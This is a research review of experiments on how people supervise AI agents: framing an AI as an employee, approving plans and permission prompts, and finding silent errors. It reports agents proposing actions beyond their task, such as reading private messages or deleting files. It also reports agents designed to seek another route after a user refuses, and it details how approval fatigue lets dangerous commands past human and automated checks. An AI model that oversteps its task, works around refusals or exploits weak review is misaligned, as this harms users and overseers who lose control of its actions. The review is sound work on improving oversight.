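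Students tested Copilot's code by hand, but they tended to ask the agent to run its code and explain what it had changed, so their checks often depended on the agent's own account. Fifty-five percent said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. These results suggest more deference to the agent, but the researchers planted no errors and did not count how often students accepted bad code without checking it. Students failed to solve 40% of the problems they attempted with the agent, and the results don't separate those who trusted faulty code from those who ran out of time. The students had also used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent, and the tools date from spring 2025.

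Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*. They gave 20 people two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to carry out the whole task, while the other explained each step and automated only the trivial ones. Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the fully automatic assistant and 89 with the guided one. About three quarters of the attempts with the automatic assistant involved undoing its mistakes. One participant said it "had a mind of its own," and six gave up on it.

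These users did not let the automatic assistant's work stand, but it was also much worse at the tasks. Participants completed 35% of the spreadsheet work with it on average, compared with 88.5% with the guided assistant. Its mistakes were often easy to see, such as coloring a whole sheet instead of only the quantities above 40. The two studies are therefore compatible. People may rely on an agent's own account when its work looks fine and step in quickly when it is obviously wrong. The main danger would then be errors that are hard to see.

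People also seem less willing to use an AI at all when it would act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers that responded to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Participants then considered new tasks and picked one of the advisers, or none, for each of three roles: giving advice, writing a message that the participant would check, and acting alone. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices for giving advice and 38% for acting alone. The same people judged the same advisers in each role, so differences between products or participants can't explain the gap. The result fits the earlier argument that caution mostly affects whether people delegate. But the choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to supervise an adviser after letting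 it act, so the study provides little evidence about how carefully people check afterwards.

In a small demonstration in *From SERPs to Agents* (2026), people felt less in control of an AI search tool that planned and ran several steps than of one that searched once. Both tools only returned information and could not act on the user's behalf.

Without a direct test, researchers have to compare separate studies of chat assistants and agents, and the raw percentages can mislead. Even the chat experiments count overreliance differently. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where the doctor had first disagreed with the AI, while Yazan and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including those a participant would have chosen anyway. The AI was wrong about 29% of the time for the doctors and half the time in the warmth experiment. If people in another study approved 40% of an agent's harmful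 actions, comparing that with the doctors' 26% would not show that agents receive more deference.

Comparing effects within each study is safer. If a warm tone, compared with a neutral one, makes people accept more wrong answers from a chat assistant and approve more wrong actions by an agent, then warmth probably works in a similar way in both cases, even if the overall rates differ. But this comparison can't show whether the same person would have caught the same mistake if the AI had only given advice.

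An experiment based on Dana's email could test that. One group would receive a draft with the wrong price and send it themselves. A second group would see a prompt asking permission for an agent to send the same email. A third would learn of the email only after the agent had sent it, and would have a few minutes to correct it. Everyone would have the same price list and lose the same amount of money for a mistake. If the second group left more wrong prices uncorrected than the first, the likely cause would be that they had handed the sending over to an agent. If the third group left more uncorrected than the second, the difference would show how much the prompt helps.

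## Experiments on humanlike framing of AI that does the work

Researchers gave names and voices to machines that act for people well before today's language models. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, some had an autonomous car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others had an autonomous car with a name and a voice (Lewis, 2014, *Sensitive*). People in the humanlike car said they trusted it more, had a calmer heart rate during a simulated accident and blamed the car less for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*.

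The heart rates are useful evidence because people can't easily adjust them to please a researcher. But they reflect how safe people felt, and someone who feels safe may still be watching the road. The car was also given its name and voice together, so their effects can't be separated, and a voice can give the driver a good reason to trust the car by announcing what it is about to do.

Many robot studies also measure feelings. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which people took a timed math quiz with hints from a robot. Depending on the condition, the robot was always right, admitted its mistakes, blamed the user or seemed indifferent. Gestures, voice and expressiveness increased the trust that participants reported in a questionnaire. Because the robot only gave hints, it was closer to a chat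 assistant with a body than to an agent.

In a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but how much they relied on its advice depended on how good the advice was. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of whether almost-human machines seem eerie and lose people's trust as a result. Most used still images or hypothetical scenarios and asked people how they felt, so they provide little evidence about what people would let such machines do.

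### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, mostly in the United States. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. The researchers recruited respondents through a commercial network of experts, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general.

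About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment on whether the job title changes how well people check an AI's work. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager was given five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets.

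Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of three introductions. The tool group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. The ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3, their AI employee, had written the drafts, had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. The third group read the same about Alex, a human who had recently joined the company.

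The introductions therefore differ in more than a name and a title. ALEX-3 has been on the team for six months, while the tool is new, and a manager might reasonably check an established assistant less. The managers also used the tool themselves, much as they would use a chat assistant, whereas ALEX-3 did the drafting as someone they supervise. This difference makes the experiment more relevant to agents, but it also means the experiment can't separate the effect of humanlike framing from that of handing over the work. To separate them, researchers would have to compare ALEX-3 with an unnamed AI system described as having the same duties and six months on the team.

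A manager can do a bad review by missing errors or by flagging text that is fine. Precision is the share of her flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that she flags. Wiles and colleagues combined the two into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Her precision is 7/10, or 0.70, her recall is 7/20, or 0.35, and her F1 score is 0.47. If only six of her flags were correct, her score would be 0.40. She couldn't get a high score by flagging everything, because flagging 100 passages, including all 20 errors, would give her perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20, and a score of 0.33.

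The F1 score can't be calculated for someone who flags nothing, so it leaves out the most extreme form of deference. The researchers had scores for 713 of the 813 managers, and the other 100 submitted no reviewed documents. Managers failed to submit about equally often in all three groups, so the missing scores probably did not distort the comparison much.

### No effect on average

Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The tool group had an average F1 score of 0.48, and the ALEX-3 group scored 0.003 lower. Given the sample size, the employee framing is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than about 0.04.

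Managers who thought a person had written the documents (the human Alex group) did no better than the tool group, scoring 0.001 lower. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that managers missed errors in an AI employee's work that others caught in a human's, but there was no such difference on average. Managers missed most of the errors whoever had supposedly made them, and the tool group caught 41%.

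When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, 76% of managers in the tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89% in the ALEX-3 group. If the other quarter of the tool group had forgotten or never noticed that they were checking a tool's work, any real effect of the label would look smaller.

The label didn't make managers more interested in adopting AI tools at work either. Companies hope that it will, Matthew Kropp, a co-author from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), said in an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). The ALEX-3 group was, however, more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points.

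### Managers whose companies list AI agents on the chart

Wiles and colleagues did find effects among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts. They argue that "AI employee" is just a phrase to most managers but changes behavior where the company has made the role official.

| Outcome | Tool group's average, companies with AI on the chart | Estimated change with ALEX-3, same companies | Estimated change with ALEX-3, other companies |
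|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | down 0.07 | up 0.02 |
| Requests for another reviewer, when a needless request had a cost | 50% | up 22 points | down 3 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points | up 1 point |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points | up 2 points |

A fall of 0.07 is like finding six errors instead of seven in the example with ten flags, a noticeable drop in checking but not a collapse. The changes at other companies were all too small to distinguish from zero.

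These results come from few people, though Wiles and colleagues do not state how many managers in the experiment worked at companies with AI on the chart. If the survey's 23% held among the 813 managers, about 187 did, or roughly 60 for each introduction, and fewer had F1 scores.

With so few managers, the estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between companies with and without AI on the chart (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.16). A difference much below 0.08 would not have been statistically significant, and significant effects found in small samples tend to be overestimates. The evidence is stronger for requests for another reviewer and weaker for responsibility, where the differences between companies miss the usual threshold for significance.

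It also matters whether the researchers chose this comparison in advance, because a study with many outcomes and many ways to divide its participants will often produce a significant difference somewhere by chance. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* a few days before it began. The public registration describes the three introductions, the main outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, but does not mention organization charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it included the comparison. The researchers asked about charts before the experiment, but in a survey that also covered many other subjects.

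The estimates may also be somewhat too large because of how the researchers calculated them. To gain precision, they assumed that working at a company with AI on its chart makes the same difference to managers in the tool group as to those in the human Alex group. This is wrong for responsibility. Managers in the Alex group assigned none to an AI, wherever they worked, while managers in the tool group assigned the AI 12% at other companies and 19% at companies with AI on the chart. Combining the two groups sets the starting point too low, so the rise with ALEX-3 looks bigger than it was.

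The published averages allow a rough comparison between the ALEX-3 and tool groups at companies with AI on the chart, without the researchers' adjustments for factors such as how well each manager had checked a document in the earlier survey. In this comparison, F1 falls by about 0.05 instead of 0.07, and requests for another reviewer rise by about 19 points instead of 22. The AI's share of responsibility rises by 5 or 6 points instead of 8, and the manager's own share falls by about 5 instead of 9. Every effect keeps the same direction, but the effects on checking and responsibility are noticeably smaller.

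Some evidence also suggests that the charts themselves matter. Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they divided the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in technology, or by company size. This makes it less likely that the result arose because companies with AI on the chart tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign managers to companies, so they can't attribute the difference between companies to the chart. Managers at companies with AI on the chart may, for example, have seen AI employees do good work, which would give them a reason to check ALEX-3 less. The researchers can still attribute the difference between ALEX-3 and the tool to how they introduced the AI.

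Managers' self-reports wouldn't have shown a problem. In the survey, 66% of managers at these companies said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

### The "18% fewer errors" in press accounts

Press accounts often present results for companies that put AI on the org chart as if they applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they identified 18% fewer errors, without mentioning any subgroup. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) repeats the 18% figure, also without mentioning a subgroup.

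The figure almost certainly describes the subgroup. BCG lists it beside a 9-point fall in managers' own accountability and an 8-point rise in the AI's, and both match the estimates for companies with AI on the chart. The figure may refer to recall instead of F1. In those companies, recall fell by 0.07 from 0.37, or about 19%, while F1 fell by about 16%. In the full sample, recall fell by less than 1%.

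Other accounts are more careful. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, writes that the overall differences were not statistically significant and that the 16% fall occurred at companies that already had AI employees. The draft with the detailed results dates from March 2026, and the researchers marked it preliminary. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a slightly different title and reports the same 16% fall and lack of effect on most managers.

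### Why managers checked less and asked for more checks

Greater trust in ALEX-3 is unlikely to explain why the same managers found fewer errors and asked more often for someone else to look. More trust should have made them want fewer reviews of any kind. Their confidence in signing off on the documents also didn't rise detectably.

Wiles told HRD that managers stop seeing the work as theirs because "it's already not my job." By contrast, she would read an email she drafted in ChatGPT before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom." According to Krass, one manager told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin, and when something goes wrong at that workplace, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

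A manager who feels less responsible has less reason to spend her own time looking for errors, since she has less to lose from a missed error if she thinks the AI will get part of the blame. She may still want someone to find the errors, and a second reviewer would take up little of her own time. Kropp described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck."

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. At companies with up to 1,000 employees, managers assigned ALEX-3 about 5.5 points more responsibility than they assigned the tool, yet their F1 scores barely changed. People can evidently give an AI more of the responsibility without checking its work less.

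Drivers, however, blamed the named car less than the car without a name. The two studies measured different things. Drivers judged the car after an accident, when their greater trust in it may have made them more forgiving, while managers divided responsibility for documents without having seen them cause any harm.

Many of the managers who asked for another reviewer were also right to do so. The researchers expected most managers to ask when it was free, as 98% of the comparison group did, so they also planned a second version of the question in which asking carried a risk. In that version, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Most reviews missed well over half of the errors, so asking was usually the better choice.

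At companies with AI on the organization chart, the ALEX-3 introduction raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. These managers may have realized that they hadn't checked very carefully. A manager who checks badly is safer for the company if they ask for help instead of signing off. The company still has to pay for two reviews, though, and the second is useful only if that reviewer doesn't also treat the errors as ALEX-3's responsibility.

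Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies make a named person responsible for each agent's work and set minimum standards for review. These recommendations follow from their explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the measures restore careful checking.

### Drafts and actions

ALEX-3 supposedly wrote drafts and did nothing else. Its managers still made the final decision on every document, as the user of a chat assistant does, and the researchers gave them 20 minutes to look for errors. An agent's user often gets neither a draft nor a reminder to check. The experiment therefore shows how a job title may affect a review that someone has already started, but not whether it makes people less likely to start one.

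Wiles and colleagues imagine an AI employee for which both questions would matter, an agent called Heath Ledger that handles a company's incoming invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and writes a short memo recommending whether to pay. A manager has to approve each payment, and her review of the memo is much like the task in the experiment. If the job title makes her read less carefully, the company may pay an incorrect invoice.

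But Heath Ledger can also request missing documents from a supplier, send the memo to whoever controls the budget, and schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, all without asking anyone first. If it sends a memo to the wrong department, the manager sees no draft and has no reason to look for one.

To test whether humanlike framing changes how people oversee an agent that sends messages and makes payments, researchers could give two groups the same agent with the same permissions and past record, but give it a person's name in one group and call it "invoice software" in the other. They would count how many wrong messages and payments each group stopped, and how often people opened the agent's records without being asked. If the groups differed only in how often they opened the records, an experiment that gave everyone a document to review would miss the effect.

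## Experiments on approving an agent's plans and actions

The managers who checked ALEX-3's documents reviewed finished work. When people approve an agent's plan or answer a permission prompt, they have to judge work the agent hasn't done yet. In most experiments on these approvals, people let through many mistakes they could have stopped.

### Correcting a plan before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. One group had no part in planning or execution. Another could edit the plan before the agent started. A third approved, corrected or replaced each action as the agent went along, and a fourth did both. Participants earned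 a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Its plan had two main steps, logging in and carrying out the transactions, and the second step had a sub-step for each transaction.

A person could follow this plan, but the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it logged in and bought the euros but never sold the dollars. To prevent this, participants had to press a button that split the second step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, but participants had to remember it while reading a plan that looked complete.

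No participant completed both transactions without taking part in the planning. The success rate was 10% among participants who could edit the plan and 13% among those who also approved each action. Approving actions without editing the plan didn't help, because the agent never proposed the sale. Participants could replace the purchase with the sale, but they couldn't add the sale as a separate step.

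Permission prompts in real products have the same weakness. If the consultant's agent forgets to move Dana's call, the consultant sees a prompt for the email and nothing about the calendar. A plan at least gives her a list to compare with what she asked for.

Across the six tasks, participants ended with a correct result this often:

| Task | Agent's plan | No part in either stage | Approved actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
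|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ reliably. Approving actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who approved each action could correct the choice, but only about 22% of them ended with the right result, compared with about 5% of the others.

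Editing could also make a plan worse, because users who can't judge a plan are as likely to spoil a good one as to fix a bad one. The agent's plan for the alarm was correct. About 92% of the participants who couldn't edit it got the right alarms, compared with about 78% of those who could.

Participants' answers about trust suggest that they couldn't tell flawed plans from correct ones. For each plan, they said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. Those who could not edit the plans trusted the three flawed ones 87% of the time on average, the same as the three correct ones. Their score for calibrated trust was therefore about 50%, the same as for someone who trusts every plan. Participants who could edit the plans also scored about 50%, although they were less confident in the plans and found the work more demanding.

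He et al. think the plans were too plausible. They were tidy and numbered, and they covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant admitted leaving most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

However, the 50% score is a little unfair to participants because it counts trusting the credit card payment plan as a mistake. That plan left out a step, but the agent still got the right result for about three quarters of the participants who couldn't edit it, so trusting it to work was reasonable. The currency plan is stronger evidence of overreliance. It failed every time the agent followed it unchanged, yet at least 80% of the participants who had to accept it trusted it.

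The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so current users would see fewer flawed plans. The remaining flaws might be no easier to spot, because newer models also write more convincing plans.

Approving a plan may still prevent some problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely the user was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies were not much better at correcting such actions once they were visible. Overall, the choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problems users encountered than on how well they dealt with them.

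This is consistent with the results for the six everyday tasks because the two experiments counted different things. An agent that skips a currency sale fails at its task but does nothing that a user would see as a problem. Chen and colleagues also found that stepping in depended both on having the right controls and on recognizing that a risky moment called for the user's judgment. More involvement did not guarantee that users would recognize this.

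### Whether confirmation makes people feel in control

Asking people for permission might make them trust an agent more or feel more in charge, even if they are poor at catching its mistakes. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with employed adults in Germany. The abstract reports 451 participants, but the main analysis covers 462. Each participant played an employee called Anna Schneider and asked a chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details. The other listed the details and waited for the participant to confirm them.

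Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The autonomy questions included whether they could control how the tasks were done. When the researchers analyzed all five ratings together, the two groups differed slightly (p = 0.047), and the version of the chatbot accounted for about 2.4% of the variation. A combined test like this can't show which version people preferred.

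None of the five ratings differed reliably on its own. Transparency came closest, with a p-value of 0.21 after correction for multiple tests. The other four had p-values of 1.00. With about 230 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in any single rating, so confirmation is unlikely to have greatly raised or lowered trust or the feeling of control.

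That may be because participants had little to lose. The trip was imaginary, and the researchers planted no errors. A consultant whose agent has just sent a client the wrong price would probably value a confirmation step more. Still, the experiment suggests that when everything goes smoothly, people hardly notice whether an agent asks them first.

### Choosing whether to delegate

Users could also protect themselves by doing the risky parts of a task by hand. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 small jobs in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. The jobs included looking up information and creating, changing and deleting records. Of the students, 23 had only the ordinary buttons and menus, 25 could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and 25 had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

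People sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, about the same as for looking something up (0.39) or creating a record (0.35). If they had matched delegation to risk, they would have used it least for deletions. They sent the fewest messages for changes to existing records (0.25), but the differences between the four kinds of job could be due to chance.

Delegation depended much more on the student. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how often they used the assistant. Even among those told to rely on it, some gave it many tasks and others rarely used it. Dizon and colleagues suggest that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they did not measure trust.

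Students told to rely on the assistant clicked about 6 times per job, compared with 10 for students without it, but all three groups took roughly 50 seconds per job. After the assistant made a change, the application took the user to the page that showed it, which made checking unusually easy.

In the earlier experiment on hypothetical choices, people were warier of an AI that would act alone, while these students let an AI delete records. But the records were in a test system, where a mistake would not have hurt them. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how careful they were, because a student could send one message about a deletion and then examine the result closely. The study is weak evidence that people would be equally relaxed about their own files, but it shows that a designer can't count on users to carry out destructive actions themselves.

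### Refusing actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also do more than its user wanted. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, including 11 that were necessary for the day's tasks and seven that went beyond them. For example, the agent offered to book the ride to the airport that the user had requested, but it also offered to buy a lounge pass without being asked.

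One group got a permission prompt for every action and refused 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, but only about 6% of the necessary ones. These participants could clearly tell the two kinds of action apart, unlike the people who judged the agent's plans in the six-task experiment.

For a second group, an AI model reviewed each action first. It let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants refused those seven 54% of the time. A much larger share of their prompts were for actions that went too far, but they were no more likely to refuse than the first group.

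The third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. This group stopped only 40% of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 that got through, 15 were allowed automatically by the rules, and participants approved the other 133 themselves.

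Their approval rates were higher for every one of the seven actions:

| Action beyond the task | Approved when every action needed permission | Approved when an AI model reviewed actions first | Approved when the user's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
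| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap comes from who got the prompts. People who most disliked the idea of an agent reading their messages could forbid it, so they never saw a prompt to refuse. But this can't explain the whole gap, since the group stopped fewer of these actions in total, even counting those its rules blocked.

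One possible explanation is that people who have just written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after random assignment had finished, which weakens the comparison. The rules group's shortfall was statistically reliable relative to the group that approved every action, but not relative to the AI-reviewed group after correction for multiple tests.

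It is also debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes. Most people were happy for the agent to call the airport, and someone might want the $12 insurance even though she hadn't asked for it. The first group's 40% approval rate for unrequested actions is therefore better read as an upper limit on overreliance. Approvals for reading private messages are harder to defend, although some users may not mind that either.

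Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, including those whose rules and approvals let the most through. There were no reliable differences between the groups.

### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on permission prompts produced a much lower refusal rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were in a study but did not know what it was measuring.

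Only 143 of the 1,053 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. It published the figures when it announced that the automated check would replace most prompts by default, a change that makes its agent more useful for long tasks that customers pay for. The company also built the check and decided what counted as dangerous. It did not describe the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

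The comparison also leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked or the testers refused in the experiment. The company says people refuse about 3% of its permission prompts in everyday use. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, those who had already seen 50 prompts could hardly tell the dangerous command from the harmless ones.

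The artificial workspace probably made the testers less careful, since losing a file would not have harmed them and some may have assumed the study's software was safe. If it halved their refusal rate, real users would refuse about 27% of dangerous commands and still approve nearly three quarters.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% is a share of testers and doesn't show how reliably each one catches dangerous commands. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch almost any dangerous command, while the rest read nothing. A company could then find its careful reviewers and give them the important decisions. Or perhaps everyone reads now and then and catches one dangerous command in seven, in which case nobody's approval would be very reliable. To tell these apart, researchers would have to plant several commands in each session, although testers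 who noticed one might start looking for others.

One advantage of including only one dangerous command per session is realism. Such commands are also rare in real work, so a tester who has just approved dozens of harmless prompts is in much the same position as a real user.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like automation complacency, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may already have differed from the others. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, and would probably have missed the command at the fifth too.

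### Why refusal rates differ so much

People stopped 60% of the unrequested actions in the simulated day but only 14% of the dangerous commands in the coding study, although the commands were presumably worse. Fatigue explains only part of this gap. Participants in the simulated day answered at most 18 prompts each, but even the coding testers who saw the dangerous command early in their session refused it only about 17% of the time.

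The wording of the prompts may matter more. Participants in the simulated day read plain descriptions that included the amount or the recipient, such as an offer to buy a $25 lounge pass. A coding agent usually shows the command it would run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes reports of agents damaging or losing people's files, points out that a user who approves a command such as "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains. The prompt looks routine and doesn't show what will happen to the files.

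Participants in the simulated day also had more reason to expect trouble than the testers did. More than a third of the actions proposed to them went beyond the task, and they had answered questions beforehand about what they would want an agent to do. The testers saw one bad command in a long run of good ones, with no warning. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. A researcher could find out by showing the same dangerous action to one group as a command and to another as a sentence describing its effect, and by varying how many harmless prompts came before it.

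### What a permission prompt can stop

A permission prompt works best when the user can see from the prompt itself that something is wrong. The consultant will notice if her agent proposes to publish her travel plans. An out-of-date price is much harder to catch, because nothing in the prompt shows that the price is old.

When an agent asks for approval also matters. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, checks at chosen points cut the total time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early in the task. They saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and made the task about 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker than a single check at the end, because participants had fewer steps to consider. But six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people would have less reason to check carefully in ordinary use.

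The agent may also try to work around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a user refuses. If the consultant refuses to let her agent email Dana a discount, it might offer the discount in a calendar invitation instead. She would then have to recognize the same mistake in a different form. The study also suggests that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone. If she is still reading the prompts, that would help her decide which ones deserve a careful look.

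In the coding study, combining the two kinds of review, with an automated check for most actions and a person as a second line of defense, would have stopped only slightly more dangerous commands than the automated check alone. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

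When an AI model screened the prompts in the simulated day, participants had fewer decisions to make but were no more likely to refuse. They still approved 46% of the actions that went too far. Screening might be expected to help, since a person who sees only the few actions the automated check is unsure about should be less fatigued.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when those actions make high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its experiment suggests that one more approval prompt in a long series would be a poor way to do this. The reviewer would probably need to consider the change separately from the other prompts, with enough time and a description of what it will do.

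## Experiments on finding errors in an agent's finished work

Users can still catch an agent's mistakes by checking its finished work. How easy that is depends partly on whether an error is visible, meaning that it comes with a sign such as a failed test or an error message. An error without such a sign is silent, like an out-of-date price in an email.

Agents often make silent errors even when they check their own work. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent with built-in verification gave plausible but wrong answers on 405 of 1,054 tasks, with no sign of failure. Passing tests do not reliably rule out errors either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of coding agents' misses came after tests had passed.

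*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how people handle both silent and visible errors. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six small tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a silent error in two and a visible error in two. Visible errors failed a set of automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem, while silent errors passed. Participants' code had to pass these checks before they could hand it over, so they could hardly overlook a visible error. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

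Participants in the programming study fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. The managers who reviewed documents from an AI tool caught a similar share, 41%. These rates depend heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find. In the programming study, participants fixed 9 of 12 silent errors in the easiest task and 1 of 12 in the hardest.

### How a silent error gets past a check

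In the easiest task, the agent wrote code to work out how much each club member owed. The code had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well.

Suppose a participant tests the code with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The code correctly returns $50, so the test, though sensible, could not have revealed the error. If she instead enters a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the code returns $50 when the answer should be zero. She then has to realize the result is wrong, correct the rule for refunds and test the code again.

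Participants could fail at any of these steps. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each silent error:

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 errors) | Round 2 (35 errors) | Both rounds (71 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 11 | 19 | 30 |
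| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it, including by other routes | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Of the 43 misses, 29 happened because participants never tested anything specific to the task. In six of these, they ran only the required checks. In the other 23, they made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. People who produced evidence of an error usually understood it, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test.

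One participant noticed that the example supplied with a task didn't test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike. "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed," the participant said. The consultant also needs to notice what her check doesn't cover. Checking the agent's email to Dana for tone and spelling won't reveal the wrong price. She'll find it only if she compares the email with her current price list.

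Asking the agent to check its own work may not help much. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that add features to a program in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents failed to notice their earlier error. Those agents were working on the next feature, so a direct request to look for errors might work better. But the user would still have to judge whether the agent checked the right thing.

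### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

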